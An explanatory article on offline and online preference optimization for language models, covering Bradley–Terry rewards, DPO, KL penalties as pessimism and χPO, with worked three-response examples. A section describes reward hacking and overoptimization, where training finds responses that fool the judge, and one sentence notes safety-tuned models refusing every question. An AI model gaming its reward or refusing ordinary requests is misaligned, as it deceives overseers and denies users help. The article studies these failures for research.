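# Optimism and pessimism in online and offline preference optimization for language models

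## How do language models learn from preferences, and what do optimism and pessimism mean there?

Preference optimization is a stage in training language models, the systems that produce text in chatbots and coding assistants. The model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and its developers then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In the preference stage, people (or an AI system) pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred one. The method spread largely because comparisons are often easier to collect than well-written examples. It belongs to a wider family of techniques called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

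The comparisons a developer collects cover only a tiny part of what a language model could write, so training must also handle responses that no one has compared. Reinforcement learning theory, the mathematics of learning from rewards, recommends pessimism when the learner has only a fixed dataset (the offline setting). Where data are thin, the learner should act on a low but plausible estimate of how good a response is. When the learner can collect new judgments during training (the online setting), the theory recommends optimism, which means acting on a high but plausible estimate so that the learner tries uncertain responses and learns how good they are. Over the past few years, researchers have applied both principles to language models. Seeking out unfamiliar responses raises safety concerns because training may also find responses that fool the judge or that a more careful model would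 never have given.

### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose a model can give only three responses to some prompt. A is ordinary, B is excellent and C is flawed. Before preference training, the model gives A 98% of the time, and B and C 1% of the time each. This initial model is called the reference model, written π_ref, so here π_ref = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Let the true quality of the responses, which no one observes directly, be 0 for A, 3 for B and −3 for C.

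To get from hidden quality to observed choices, most work in the field uses a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y a score r(y), the reward, and sets the chance that one response beats another at

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards make the choice a coin flip. A gap of 3 gives the better response a 95% chance of winning, so even B, for all its excellence, loses to A about one time in twenty. Only the gap enters the formula. Rewards of 10, 13 and 7 would produce exactly the same choices as 0, 3 and −3, which means that comparisons can pin rewards down only up to a constant for each prompt.

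Fitting a reward model runs this formula backwards. Given a list of comparisons, each with a winner and a loser, training looks for the reward function under which the recorded choices were most probable. That is maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimizing

−Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

In practice, the reward function is a neural network, often the fine-tuned language model itself with an extra layer that outputs a single number. If judges compare A with B 100 times and B wins 95, the fitted gap is log(95/5), or 2.94, close to the true 3. If they compare the two only once and B wins, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap widens and never reaches a maximum, so the fitted gap depends more on the limits the designers set on the reward model than on the evidence.

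Evidence about rare responses is usually this limited. When both responses in each pair come from the reference model, only about 2% of pairs contain B, and about 2% contain C. A hundred comparisons would include two with B on average, and would have a 13% chance of including none. Coverage means how well the data, or the reference model, include the responses that a good model would give.

### The price of leaving the reference model

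With a reward in hand, training could simply push the model toward whatever scores highest. The result would be a model that always gave its single top-scoring response. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a model tuned this way on a reward for safety tends to refuse every question. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference model:

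E_π[r] − β·KL(π || π_ref).

Here π is the model in training, or policy, and E_π[r] is the average reward of its responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those responses. It is zero when π matches the reference model π_ref and grows as π gives more probability to responses that π_ref would rarely produce. The number β sets the strength of the KL penalty. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain the penalty as a way to keep the model where the reward model is accurate and to keep its answers varied. This rationale has led some researchers to read it as a form of pessimism.

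The objective has an exact solution. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot pay, so the quantity r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every response. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and then everything is rescaled.

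For the three responses, with the true rewards, the solution works out as follows.

| Response | True reward | Reference model | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 0 | 98% | 83.0% | 19.5% |
| B, rare and excellent | 3 | 1% | 17.0% | 80.5% |
| C, rare and flawed | −3 | 1% | 0.04% | 0.0005% |

At β = 1, B's weight rises by a factor of e³, about 20, from 0.01 to 0.20. A's weight stays at 0.98 and C's falls to almost zero, so B gets 0.20 out of a total of 1.18, or 17%. Halving β squares the factor to e⁶, which raises B's weight to about 4.03, or 80% of a total of 5.01. It also raises the average true reward from 0.51 to 2.41 and the divergence from the reference model from 0.34 to 3.2 nats (the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms).

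If the rewards are correct, lowering β seems only to help, and the only limit is how likely each response was under the reference model. If B had started at one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, β = 0.5 would have raised it to just 4%. A response that the reference model never gives stays at zero probability, whatever its reward.

### Skipping the reward model

No one can compute Z for real text, because it is a sum over every possible response. The usual method has been to fit a reward model and then approach the optimum by reinforcement learning, repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them, and adjusting the language model. This works, but it takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

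Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets around the problem by reading the solution in the other direction. If the tuned model is the reference model reweighted by reward, then anyone who has both models can recover the reward:

r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

The example shows this at work. At β = 1, tuning multiplies B's probability by 17.0 and A's by 0.847. The logarithms of those factors are 2.83 and −0.17, and they differ by exactly 3, the true gap between B and A. The unknown β·log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the subtraction, and the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing but the difference. One can therefore put the log-ratios straight into the maximum-likelihood formula and train the language model on

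−Σ log σ( β·log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β·log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser)) ).

DPO uses no separate reward model and needs no fresh samples during training. Each step makes the winner of a pair more likely and the loser less likely, with a weight that depends on how badly the current model orders the pair. Every pair has a weight of one half while the model still equals the reference model. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin get weights near zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In their tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, covering sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, DPO did at least as well as the reinforcement learning method it replaced.

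DPO and explicit reward modeling fit the same Bradley–Terry likelihood to the same comparisons, so a response that appears in only one pair is as uncertain under DPO as under an explicit reward model.

### Two ways to run the loop

Offline training uses a fixed dataset of response pairs, often sampled from the reference model, with a label for each pair. Training either fits a reward to the labels and then optimizes the model against it, or does both at once with DPO. No new labels are collected, however much the model changes. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the trained model gives B four times out of five, even though only one pair in fifty in the dataset contained B.

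Online training turns the same ingredients into a cycle. In the version of Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, one round goes like this:

1. Draw a new prompt and sample two responses from the current model.
2. Ask a judge (a person, a reward model or another AI) which is better, and add the answer to the dataset.
3. Refit the reward on all the comparisons so far.
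4. Optimize the model against the refitted reward, still with a penalty for leaving the original reference model, and go back to the first step.

Real projects collect preferences in batches and seldom start without data. Xiong and colleagues report that the teams behind Claude and LLaMA 2 typically repeated the cycle about once a week, collecting new preferences from crowdworkers on each new model. The LLaMA 2 team began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept using them throughout.

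In the cycle, the model's own samples determine which responses get labeled. Once B makes up 80% of the responses, nearly a third of all sampled pairs compare B with A, so the labels soon provide plenty of evidence to correct any error in B's score. But the model rarely samples C by then, so an error in C's score could last for a very long time.

### Confidence bounds, with two arms

Optimism and pessimism are easiest to see in the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A learner repeatedly chooses among several arms, each of which gives a random reward around an unknown average, and tries to maximize its total reward.

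For example, two arms might each give rewards with a standard deviation of 1. The first appears 100 times in the data, with an average reward of 1.0, and the second appears 4 times, with an average of 1.1. An average of N draws has a standard error of 1/√N, so a band of two standard errors on either side runs from 0.8 to 1.2 for the first arm and from 0.1 to 2.1 for the second. The bottom of each band is a lower confidence bound, and the top is an upper confidence bound. A pessimistic rule picks the arm with the highest lower bound, which is the first (0.8 against 0.1), while an optimistic rule picks the arm with the highest upper bound, which is the second (2.1 against 1.2).

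Suppose the second arm's true average is 0.5, and its four early payouts were lucky. Luck like that happens about 12% of the time. An offline learner that trusts the raw averages picks the second arm and loses an average of 0.5 on every future choice, because it gets no new data to correct the mistake. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation. The choice and the estimation error come from the same data, so picking the highest estimate tends to pick an arm whose estimate is too high. The problem gets worse with many arms, because at least one rarely sampled arm will nearly always have been lucky. Choosing by the lower bound instead of the raw average guards against this.

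An online learner that makes the same mistake soon corrects it. It pulls the second arm, and if the new payouts average 0.5, that arm's upper bound falls below 1.2 after about eleven pulls. The learner then returns to the first arm, having lost about 5.5 units.

The opposite error, an underestimate, shows why online learners need optimism. Suppose the second arm's true average is 1.5, but its first four payouts happen to average 0.9. A learner that follows the observed averages stays with the first arm and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. Online, a learner tests its overestimates by acting on them, but it doesn't test an underestimate unless something makes it try the arm again. Here, an optimistic learner tries the arm again because its upper bound is 1.9. Offline, a pessimistic learner also passes over this better arm and misses its higher average payout, but four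 observations, with no way to collect more, are not enough to justify choosing it.

Assume each arm's true average lies inside its band. The pessimist picks the arm with the highest lower bound, so that arm's true average is at least the best arm's lower bound. That bound is at most one band-width below the best arm's true average, so the pessimist loses no more than the width of the best arm's band, however poor the data on the other arms. Jin and colleagues prove a general version for decisions that unfold over many steps, in which the loss depends on how well the dataset covers the best course of action, not on how well it covers everything else.

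By the same reasoning, applied to upper bounds, an optimistic algorithm loses at most the width of the confidence band of the arm it chooses. Online, that band narrows with every pull, but offline it stays the same width because no new data arrive. This is why the offline penalty of Jin and colleagues can be the online exploration bonus with its sign reversed, even though pessimism "works for drastically different reasons", as Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) write in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*.

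In the three-response example, any method that measures uncertainty by how often a response has come up can't distinguish B from C before either is labeled. An optimistic method tries both, and a pessimistic one avoids both. Only a label can show which response is excellent and which is flawed, so the case for optimism depends on that label being right.

Language models also can't use counts as bandit algorithms do, because almost every possible response has come up zero times. Cen and colleagues note that confidence intervals for neural networks are extremely difficult to construct, and give this as a key reason why DPO has no explicit pessimism and why online AI feedback, a version of DPO in which a language model labels fresh responses during training, has no deliberate exploration. Methods that do add optimism or pessimism use substitutes for the interval, such as an exploration bonus,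 a term in the training loss that favors responses the model has rarely produced.

### When the score and the goal come apart

The arithmetic for A, B and C used the true rewards, which are never available in training. Training uses a judge's choices, or a reward model fitted to them. Reward hacking means scoring well with that judge or reward model without doing what its designers wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) has nearly the same definition, doing well on the stand-in reward but not on the true one. Reward hacking is hard to rule out in principle. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that, over the set of all possible policies, raising a stand-in reward is guaranteed never to lower the true one only in trivial cases.

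Overoptimization occurs when the learned reward keeps rising during training while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large reward model in place of human judges, so they could check the "true" score at every stage. As they optimized against smaller reward models trained on the large model's labels, the true score first rose and then fell.

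The distance a model can safely move from its reference model grows only slowly with the amount of preference data used to train the reward model. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove, for a simplified setting with independent, normally distributed rewards, that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence from the reference model. Once K reaches about log M, more divergence adds no gain and risks overoptimization. Increasing M from a thousand to a million therefore only doubles the useful divergence. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, though the preferences came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model rather than people.

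## Is a penalty for leaving the reference model a form of pessimism?

Pessimism keeps a learner close to the responses it has good evidence about. When the preference data come from the reference model, these are mostly the responses that model already gives, so the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its reference, has a similar effect. An exact identity supports treating the penalty as a form of pessimism. But the penalty does not depend on how many labels a response has received, and theory from 2025 and 2026 quantifies how much this difference matters.

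### The penalty as a worst case

The penalized objective is equal to the outcome of a game. An imagined adversary lowers the reward of each response y by an amount Δ(y), pays a price for doing so, and leaves the model to collect what remains:

E_π[r] − β·KL(π || π_ref) = min over Δ of { E_π[r − Δ] + β·log E_π_ref[exp(Δ/β)] }.

The left side is the quantity that training maximizes. On the right, the first term is the model's average reward after the cuts, and the second is the adversary's penalty for making them, averaged over the reference model's responses.

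To prove the identity, pick any Δ and use it to reweight the reference model, just as the previous section reweighted it by reward:

q(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(Δ(y)/β) / E_π_ref[exp(Δ/β)].

Taking the logarithm of π(y)/q(y), averaging over the responses of π and multiplying by β gives

β·KL(π || q) = β·KL(π || π_ref) − E_π[Δ] + β·log E_π_ref[exp(Δ/β)].

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero. Rearranging and adding E_π[r] to both sides gives

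E_π[r] − β·KL(π || π_ref) ≤ E_π[r − Δ] + β·log E_π_ref[exp(Δ/β)].

This holds for every Δ, so the penalized objective can't exceed the minimum. The two sides are equal when q is the same as π, which happens at

Δ(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The adversary's best move is to lower the reward of every response that the model gives more often than the reference model does, and to raise the reward of every response that it gives less often.

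The adversary incurs only a small penalty for lowering the rewards of responses that the reference model rarely gives. A model that relies on those responses can therefore lose a lot of reward, which is why the model stays close to the reference model. In the three-response example at β = 1, the adversary's penalty for lowering a reward by 3 is 0.17 for B, which the reference model gives 1% of the time, and 2.98 for A, which it gives 98% of the time.

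Against the tuned model from that example, the adversary cuts B's reward by 2.83 and raises A's by 0.17 and C's by 3.17. Every response is then worth 0.17, which is also the value of the penalized objective (an average reward of 0.51, less a divergence of 0.34). The previous section used this condition to solve for the tuned model. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) explain it as an equilibrium of the game, in which the model gains nothing by favoring one response over another once the adversary has made its best move.

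They also turn the identity into a guarantee. Suppose the reward used in training exceeds the true reward by Δ(y) on each response y, and these errors satisfy E_π_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1. Then the model's average true reward is at least the value of the penalized objective. Under this condition, an overestimate on one response has to come with an underestimate on another. A smaller β shrinks the set of errors that the guarantee covers. Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that a designer could translate uncertainty about a reward into such a penalty, and mention learning from human preferences as a case where this would be useful.

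The penalty is a form of pessimism in the sense that it prepares a model for a reward that is worse than it looks. The problem is that the adversary's options depend only on β and the reference model.

### What the penalty does not count

Pessimism, as the previous section described it, subtracts an amount that shrinks as evidence comes in. A worked-out version appears in Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*. Their learner has a fixed dataset of noisy scores for responses to a finite set of prompts. For each response, the algorithm averages the N scores on record and subtracts

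b = √(4·log(2SA/δ) / N),

where S is the number of prompts, A is the number of possible responses to each, and δ is the chance of error that the designer will accept. The algorithm then reweights the reference model by the lowered rewards in the usual way. It therefore uses both devices at once, a KL penalty and a subtraction based on counts.

The three-response example shows why someone might want both. Suppose the dataset merges comparisons from several sources. B was compared with A 400 times and won 381, which gives a fitted gap of 3.0. C was compared with A only once and won, a fluke that happens about one time in twenty under the true rewards. As the previous section explained, a single win has no maximum-likelihood fit, so suppose the designers' limit on the reward model caps C's reward at 3. Each lower bound in the table is the low end of a 95% confidence interval for the win rate,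 converted into a reward.

| Response | True reward | Record against A | Learned reward | Tuned on learned reward, β = 1 | Lower bound | Tuned on lower bound, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | – | 0 | 70.9% | 0 | 88.9% |
| B | 3 | 381 of 400 | 3 | 14.5% | 2.5 | 11.1% |
| C | −3 | 1 of 1 | 3 | 14.5% | −3.7 | 0.02% |

The KL penalty alone treats B and C identically because both started at 1% and have the same learned reward, even though B's reward is based on 400 comparisons and C's on a single lucky one. At β = 0.5 each gets 44.6%, and their shares are equal at any β, so the true average reward stays at 0, the same as the reference model's. With the lower bounds, B loses a little, C almost disappears, and the true average rises to about 0.33.

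The penalty works better as a stand-in for a count when the reference model generated the dataset. A response with probability π_ref(y) then appears about n·π_ref(y) times among n samples, so moving toward a response with few labels also incurs a large penalty. However, a hundred times more labels cuts the subtraction b to a tenth, while the KL penalty for giving B 17% of the time is the same after a million comparisons as after ten.

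### Lower bounds for comparisons of text

Ji and colleagues assume direct scores and countable responses, and neither assumption fits preference data for language models.

Comparisons are less informative than scores when one response is much better than the other. The information a comparison gives about the size of the gap between them is proportional to the slope of the logistic function, which is 0.25 at a tie and 0.045 at a gap of 3. Measuring a gap of 3 to a given precision therefore takes about five and a half times as many comparisons as measuring a gap near zero. Xiong and colleagues include the slope at a gap of B in their analysis as the constant 1/(2 + e^(−B) + e^B), where B is their bound on the reward model's weights. This constant shrinks exponentially as B grows.

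As the previous section noted, counts are of little use for text. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, instead measure how much two candidate reward functions that nearly agree on the data could still disagree about a given response. The pessimistic subtraction is proportional to that possible disagreement. If one response's reward gives no information about another's, the measure reduces to the inverse of the response's frequency. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the text, an unlabeled response can still have a tight bound if its features are common among labeled responses. For neural networks, the paper points only to heuristic approximations.

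Xiong and colleagues credit Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) with starting the theoretical study of offline preference learning with a provably efficient pessimistic algorithm. Their own contribution was to study the objective developers use in practice, which includes the KL penalty. They show that learning from a fixed dataset is sample-efficient for this objective when the reward estimate is conservative, and they derive ways to build this conservatism into both reinforcement learning and DPO. Without conservatism, they argue, existing offline methods need a dataset that uniformly covers the whole space of prompts and responses, which is extremely hard to get because the number of responses grows exponentially with length.

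### Covering one policy instead of all of them

The theory has a precise way of stating how much coverage a method needs. Single-policy concentrability is the largest factor by which the best policy π* raises any response above its probability in the data. If the reference model generated the data, it is

C* = max over y of π*(y)/π_ref(y).

Here π* is the best policy for the penalized objective with the true rewards. In the three-response example, π* gives B 17% of the time at β = 1 and 80.5% at β = 0.5, so C* is 17 and 80.5, respectively.

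All-policy concentrability takes the maximum over every policy the learner might consider, including one that always answers C. In the example this maximum is 100, since C starts at 1%. If C started at one in a million, the maximum would be a million, while C* would hardly change. A guarantee that depends on C* is therefore much more useful. Pessimism can provide one because, as in the bandit example, its loss depends only on the data for the best choice.

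The KL penalty alone limits C*. The best policy is π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is at least exp(r_min/β) and r_min is the lowest reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy makes no response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it is under the reference model. This is the best argument for doing without pessimism, because if every candidate for the best policy stays within a fixed factor of the reference model, data from the reference model already cover all of them to some degree.

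### Does the penalty suffice alone?

The recent results measure a learned policy by its shortfall, the penalized objective of the best policy minus that of the learned one, both computed with the true reward. Without a penalty, the number of samples needed to reduce the shortfall to ε is typically proportional to 1/ε², so halving it takes four times the data. With a KL penalty, the number can be proportional to 1/ε.

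Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, use two facts that explain the gain. They need them for games, but the same reasoning applies to a single model. The shortfall of a policy π equals β·KL(π || π*). And if two policies reweight the same reference model by different rewards, the KL divergence between them is at most half the square of the largest difference in r/β. Putting these together,

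shortfall ≤ (largest reward error)² / (2β).

At β = 1, a learner with the penalty loses at most 0.005 from a reward error of 0.1. Without the penalty, a learner that picks the response with the highest estimate could lose 0.2 from errors of that size. Reward errors shrink like 1/√n, so their squares shrink like 1/n.

"Largest" here covers every response, including those with one label or none, so a useful theorem has to replace it with an average over responses that the data cover. According to a comparison by Zhao and colleagues, one earlier analysis did this with plain reward estimates and reached 1/ε, but it assumed all-policy coverage. Xiong and colleagues' pessimistic analysis needed coverage of just the best policy (single-policy coverage) but reached only 1/ε². Zhao and colleagues were the first to reach 1/ε under single-policy coverage, and they did it with pessimism. They also prove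 that no algorithm can avoid the factor C*.

For finite sets of prompts and responses, Ji and colleagues pin the answer down almost completely. Up to logarithmic factors, the pessimistic algorithm's shortfall after n samples is at most

min{ S·A·C*/(β·n), √(S·A·C*/n) },

and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. With β fixed, enough data always brings the fast 1/n rate. With the dataset fixed, lowering β eventually brings back the slow one, because a weak penalty leaves a problem that is much like ordinary reward maximization. Taken literally, A would be the number of possible texts and the bound would be empty. For text, the versions that matter replace S·A with a measure of how rich the class of reward functions is, and they assume that the class contains the true reward.

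*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) drops pessimism. The learner fits a reward to the comparisons and reweights the reference model by it, without subtracting anything for uncertainty, and the number of samples needed still grows only as 1/ε. The proof relies on the fact that any candidate for the best policy differs from the reference model by at most a bounded factor. In the paper's simulations, this approach did about as well as more elaborate ones. The penalty for leaving the reference model is therefore enough if we only care how the error shrinks with more data.

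But the bound now includes a factor of exp(1/β) where the pessimistic one had C*, and the exponential factor can be much larger. In the three-response example, rewards span a range of 6, so the factor is exp(6/β). At β = 1 it is 403, while C* is 17. At β = 0.5 it is about 163,000, while C* is 80.5. As β goes to zero, the exponential factor grows without limit, but C* levels off at 100 because B's probability can't go above 100%.

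The table with C's lucky win shows where the exponential comes from. With the true rewards, the best policy at β = 1 gives C 0.04% of the time. The model tuned on the learned reward gives it 14.5% of the time, which is 345 times as often. At β = 0.5, the ratio is about 90,000. Reweighting makes the excess probability grow exponentially with the overestimate, and a proof without pessimism has to account for that.

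These factors come from upper bounds, which may be loose, but a smaller example suggests that the weakness is real, at least for a plain fit to a small number of separate responses. In this example there is no B, and the reference model gives C one time in ten thousand and A the rest. C again wins its only comparison and gets a learned reward of 3. The tuned model then gives C, the flawed response, 0.2% of the time at β = 1, 3.9% at β = 0.5, and 94% at β = 0.25. Yet C* is almost exactly 1, because the best policy is nearly identical to the reference model, so a pessimistic learner would find the problem easy. Responses that appear only once among n comparisons tend to have a reference probability of around 1/n, so the plain method is safe from such flukes only when n is well above exp(3/β), which is about 160,000 at β = 0.25.

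### Games and longer tasks

Some researchers drop the Bradley–Terry assumption, under which each response has a single score, and treat training as a game in which two models compete to have their responses preferred. A KL penalty discourages both from leaving the reference model, and the goal is an equilibrium where neither can gain by changing. An earlier pessimistic analysis of this game reached an error of 1/√n. Zhang and colleagues reach a smaller error of 1/n with a plain least-squares estimate, and the game's symmetry lets them avoid an exponential factor.

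This is the most favorable result for the penalty alone, but it depends heavily on its coverage assumption. The data must cover every pairing in which one player plays the equilibrium strategy and the other plays any strategy, including always answering C. Earlier work had shown that offline learning in such games requires coverage this broad. With such coverage, few responses are poorly labeled, so pessimism has little to guard against.

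*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) also obtains a 1/n rate without pessimism, in games with m players whose interests may partly align. The bound again has an exponential dependence, here exp(m/β). The data must cover every case in which one player deviates while the others follow the reference model. A designer can check this condition before training because it depends on the reference model, which is known, rather than on the unknown equilibrium.

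The exponential grows much faster when a task has several steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) studies Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action from recorded sequences of decisions. Without pessimism, the algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to exp(H(H+1)/β)/ε for a task of H steps. With five steps and β = 1, the exponential factor is about 10 trillion. Adding a count-based subtraction to the same algorithm keeps the 1/ε rate and removes the explicit exponential factor.

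They also allow the data to come from a policy other than the reference model. The KL penalty then no longer keeps the learned policy close to the data, and the coverage condition has to compare the best policy with the policy that generated the data. Merged preference datasets create the same problem for language models.

The need for pessimism depends on the divergence. For penalties that rise more steeply than KL as a response becomes more common than it was under the reference model, such as the chi-squared divergence, Zhao and colleagues prove the 1/ε rate without pessimism or a coverage condition. Forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the trained model's, seems to offer less protection because it stays finite even if the trained model gives responses that the reference model never gives, and offline data contain nothing about those. Zhao, Ji and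 colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, also obtain the 1/ε rate for forward KL, again with a pessimistic reward estimate.

All of these shortfalls are relative to the best policy under the penalty, and that policy changes with β. Hao and colleagues point out that raising β in proportion to H² could cancel their exponential factor. The best policy would then move toward the reference model, until the reference model itself might meet the accuracy target without any data. So a strong KL penalty can replace pessimism partly because the best policy under it improves less on the reference model. With a penalty weak enough to let B rise from 1% to 80%, the learner depends on the reward estimates for rare responses, and the penalty doesn't account for how much evidence supports each estimate.

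## When does the penalty fail to protect against a wrong reward?

The KL penalty protects a model by making rare responses expensive, but the price is low. Suppose the reference model behaves in some unwanted way once in a million responses, and the learned reward happens to score that behavior highly. The cheapest way to raise its probability from q to α is to leave all other responses in their old proportions, which costs

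KL = α·log(α/q) + (1 − α)·log((1 − α)/(1 − q)).

When q is one in a million, a divergence of 0.1 nats allows the behavior in up to 1.2% of responses. The limit rises to 9.5% at 1 nat, 41% at 5 nats, and 100% at 13.8 nats (the logarithm of a million). Because the limit depends on q through its logarithm, a smaller q adds little protection. At a divergence of 5 nats, a behavior a thousand times rarer can still appear in 27% of responses.

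Designers often set the KL penalty coefficient β instead of a KL budget. If a behavior has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model and all other responses score about the same, it makes up more than half of the trained model's responses once its learned reward exceeds theirs by 13.8β. At β = 0.1 that is a lead of 1.4, which under the Bradley–Terry model means winning about four comparisons out of five. The penalty's protection therefore depends on how large the learned reward's errors can be on rare responses, and on whether bad responses are rare under the reference model.

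### Too few labels

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) construct a case in which DPO does badly at every β. The dataset has n comparisons, all sampled from the reference model. One safe response makes up half of the samples and has a true reward of 1/2. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), and one of them has reward 1. All other responses have reward 0. The learner knows all of this except which rare response is the good one, so it has only two candidate reward functions.

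At least 6% of the time, neither rare response appears in the data. Both candidates then fit equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. With 1,000 comparisons and β = 0.072, DPO then gives the safe response and the worthless one a probability of about 50% each. Halving β raises the worthless response's probability to 99.9%. More data doesn't remove the problem, because the β at which it begins, 1/(2 log n), falls very slowly as n grows. A larger β keeps the worthless response rare, but it also keeps the model from acting on what the data show. In a version of the example with a second prompt, the loss at larger β is at least proportional to 1/log n, which only halves when the number of comparisons grows from a thousand to a million.

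The fast rates in the previous section are consistent with this because they assume a fixed β and compare a policy only with the best one under the same penalty. Huang and colleagues instead measure true reward alone, against any policy that the data cover well. Doing well by that measure requires shrinking β as data accumulate, which makes the factor exp(1/β) grow without bound.

Several groups, including Cen and colleagues, tried to repair DPO by adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which rewards the model for keeping the reference model's responses likely. The term comes from a properly pessimistic problem: find the policy that does best under the worst reward function that still fits the data. That problem is hard to solve for a language model, so the derivation swaps the order and chooses the reward before the policy. The swap is harmless if the average of any two candidate reward functions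 is also a candidate, as it is when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features. Reward functions represented by neural networks don't have this property, and neither do the two candidates in the example. The two rare responses are equally likely under the reference model, so the added term has the same value for both candidates and can't help choose between them. DPO with the extra term therefore fails just as plain DPO does, although the original pessimistic problem would have led to a good policy.

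The construction relies on a tiny set of candidates and an unfavorable tie-break. It rules out a general single-policy guarantee for these methods, but it does not show how often they fail on real data.

### A penalty that matches the uncertainty

The remedy in Huang and colleagues is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the trained model's responses, minus one. (They scale it slightly differently.) The reason for choosing it takes one line. Let e(y) be the error of the learned reward on response y. Then, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

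E_π[|e|] = E_π_ref[(π/π_ref)·|e|] ≤ √(1 + χ²(π || π_ref)) · √(E_π_ref[e²]).

The last factor is the reward's typical error on the reference model's responses, which more preference data will reduce. The factor before it bounds how much that error can grow when the model moves from π_ref to π, and KL gives no comparable bound.

The change to DPO is small. Wherever its loss has log(π/π_ref), the new method, called χPO, has

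π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref),

and it clips the resulting reward gaps to a fixed range. The logarithm stays because DPO's shortcut needs a penalty that keeps every probability above zero, so χPO in effect charges for both divergences at once. If rewards span a range R, the best policy under this mixed penalty can make a response at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as before, whereas under KL alone the limit is exp(R/β).

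The previous section had an example in which a flawed response, C, started at one in ten thousand and got a learned reward of 3 from a single lucky win. The two penalties treat it very differently:

| β | C's share, KL penalty | C's share, mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 0.05% |
| 0.25 | 94% | 0.11% |

Using the same β for both penalties overstates the mixed penalty's advantage, because it allows much less improvement under the mixed penalty than under KL. In the original three-response example with the true rewards, β = 0.5 raised the excellent response B from 1% to 80% under KL, but raises it only to about 5% under the mixed penalty. Getting B to 80% under the mixed penalty takes a β of about 0.035, and at that setting the lucky C would reach 0.8%, against 3.9% under KL. That is a nearly fivefold reduction, but far smaller than the one in the bottom row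 of the table.

For the mixed penalty, Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on single-policy coverage, with a loss that shrinks like 1/√n. The guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the language model can represent the ideal policy. The best β also depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, which nobody knows in advance. A β set without that knowledge gives a somewhat weaker bound.

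They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
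| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At its best setting, DPO did about as well as χPO. The 0.7-point difference is well within the error bars, so the experiment does not show that χPO reaches higher quality than a well-tuned DPO. DPO did much worse when training ran longer or the penalty was weak, while χPO lost much less. Some of this follows from the arithmetic above, since χPO at a given β stays closer to the reference model. Even so, no setting of χPO in the table fell below 48%, so a designer who chooses a poor β loses much less with χPO.

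### Rare responses with enormous scores

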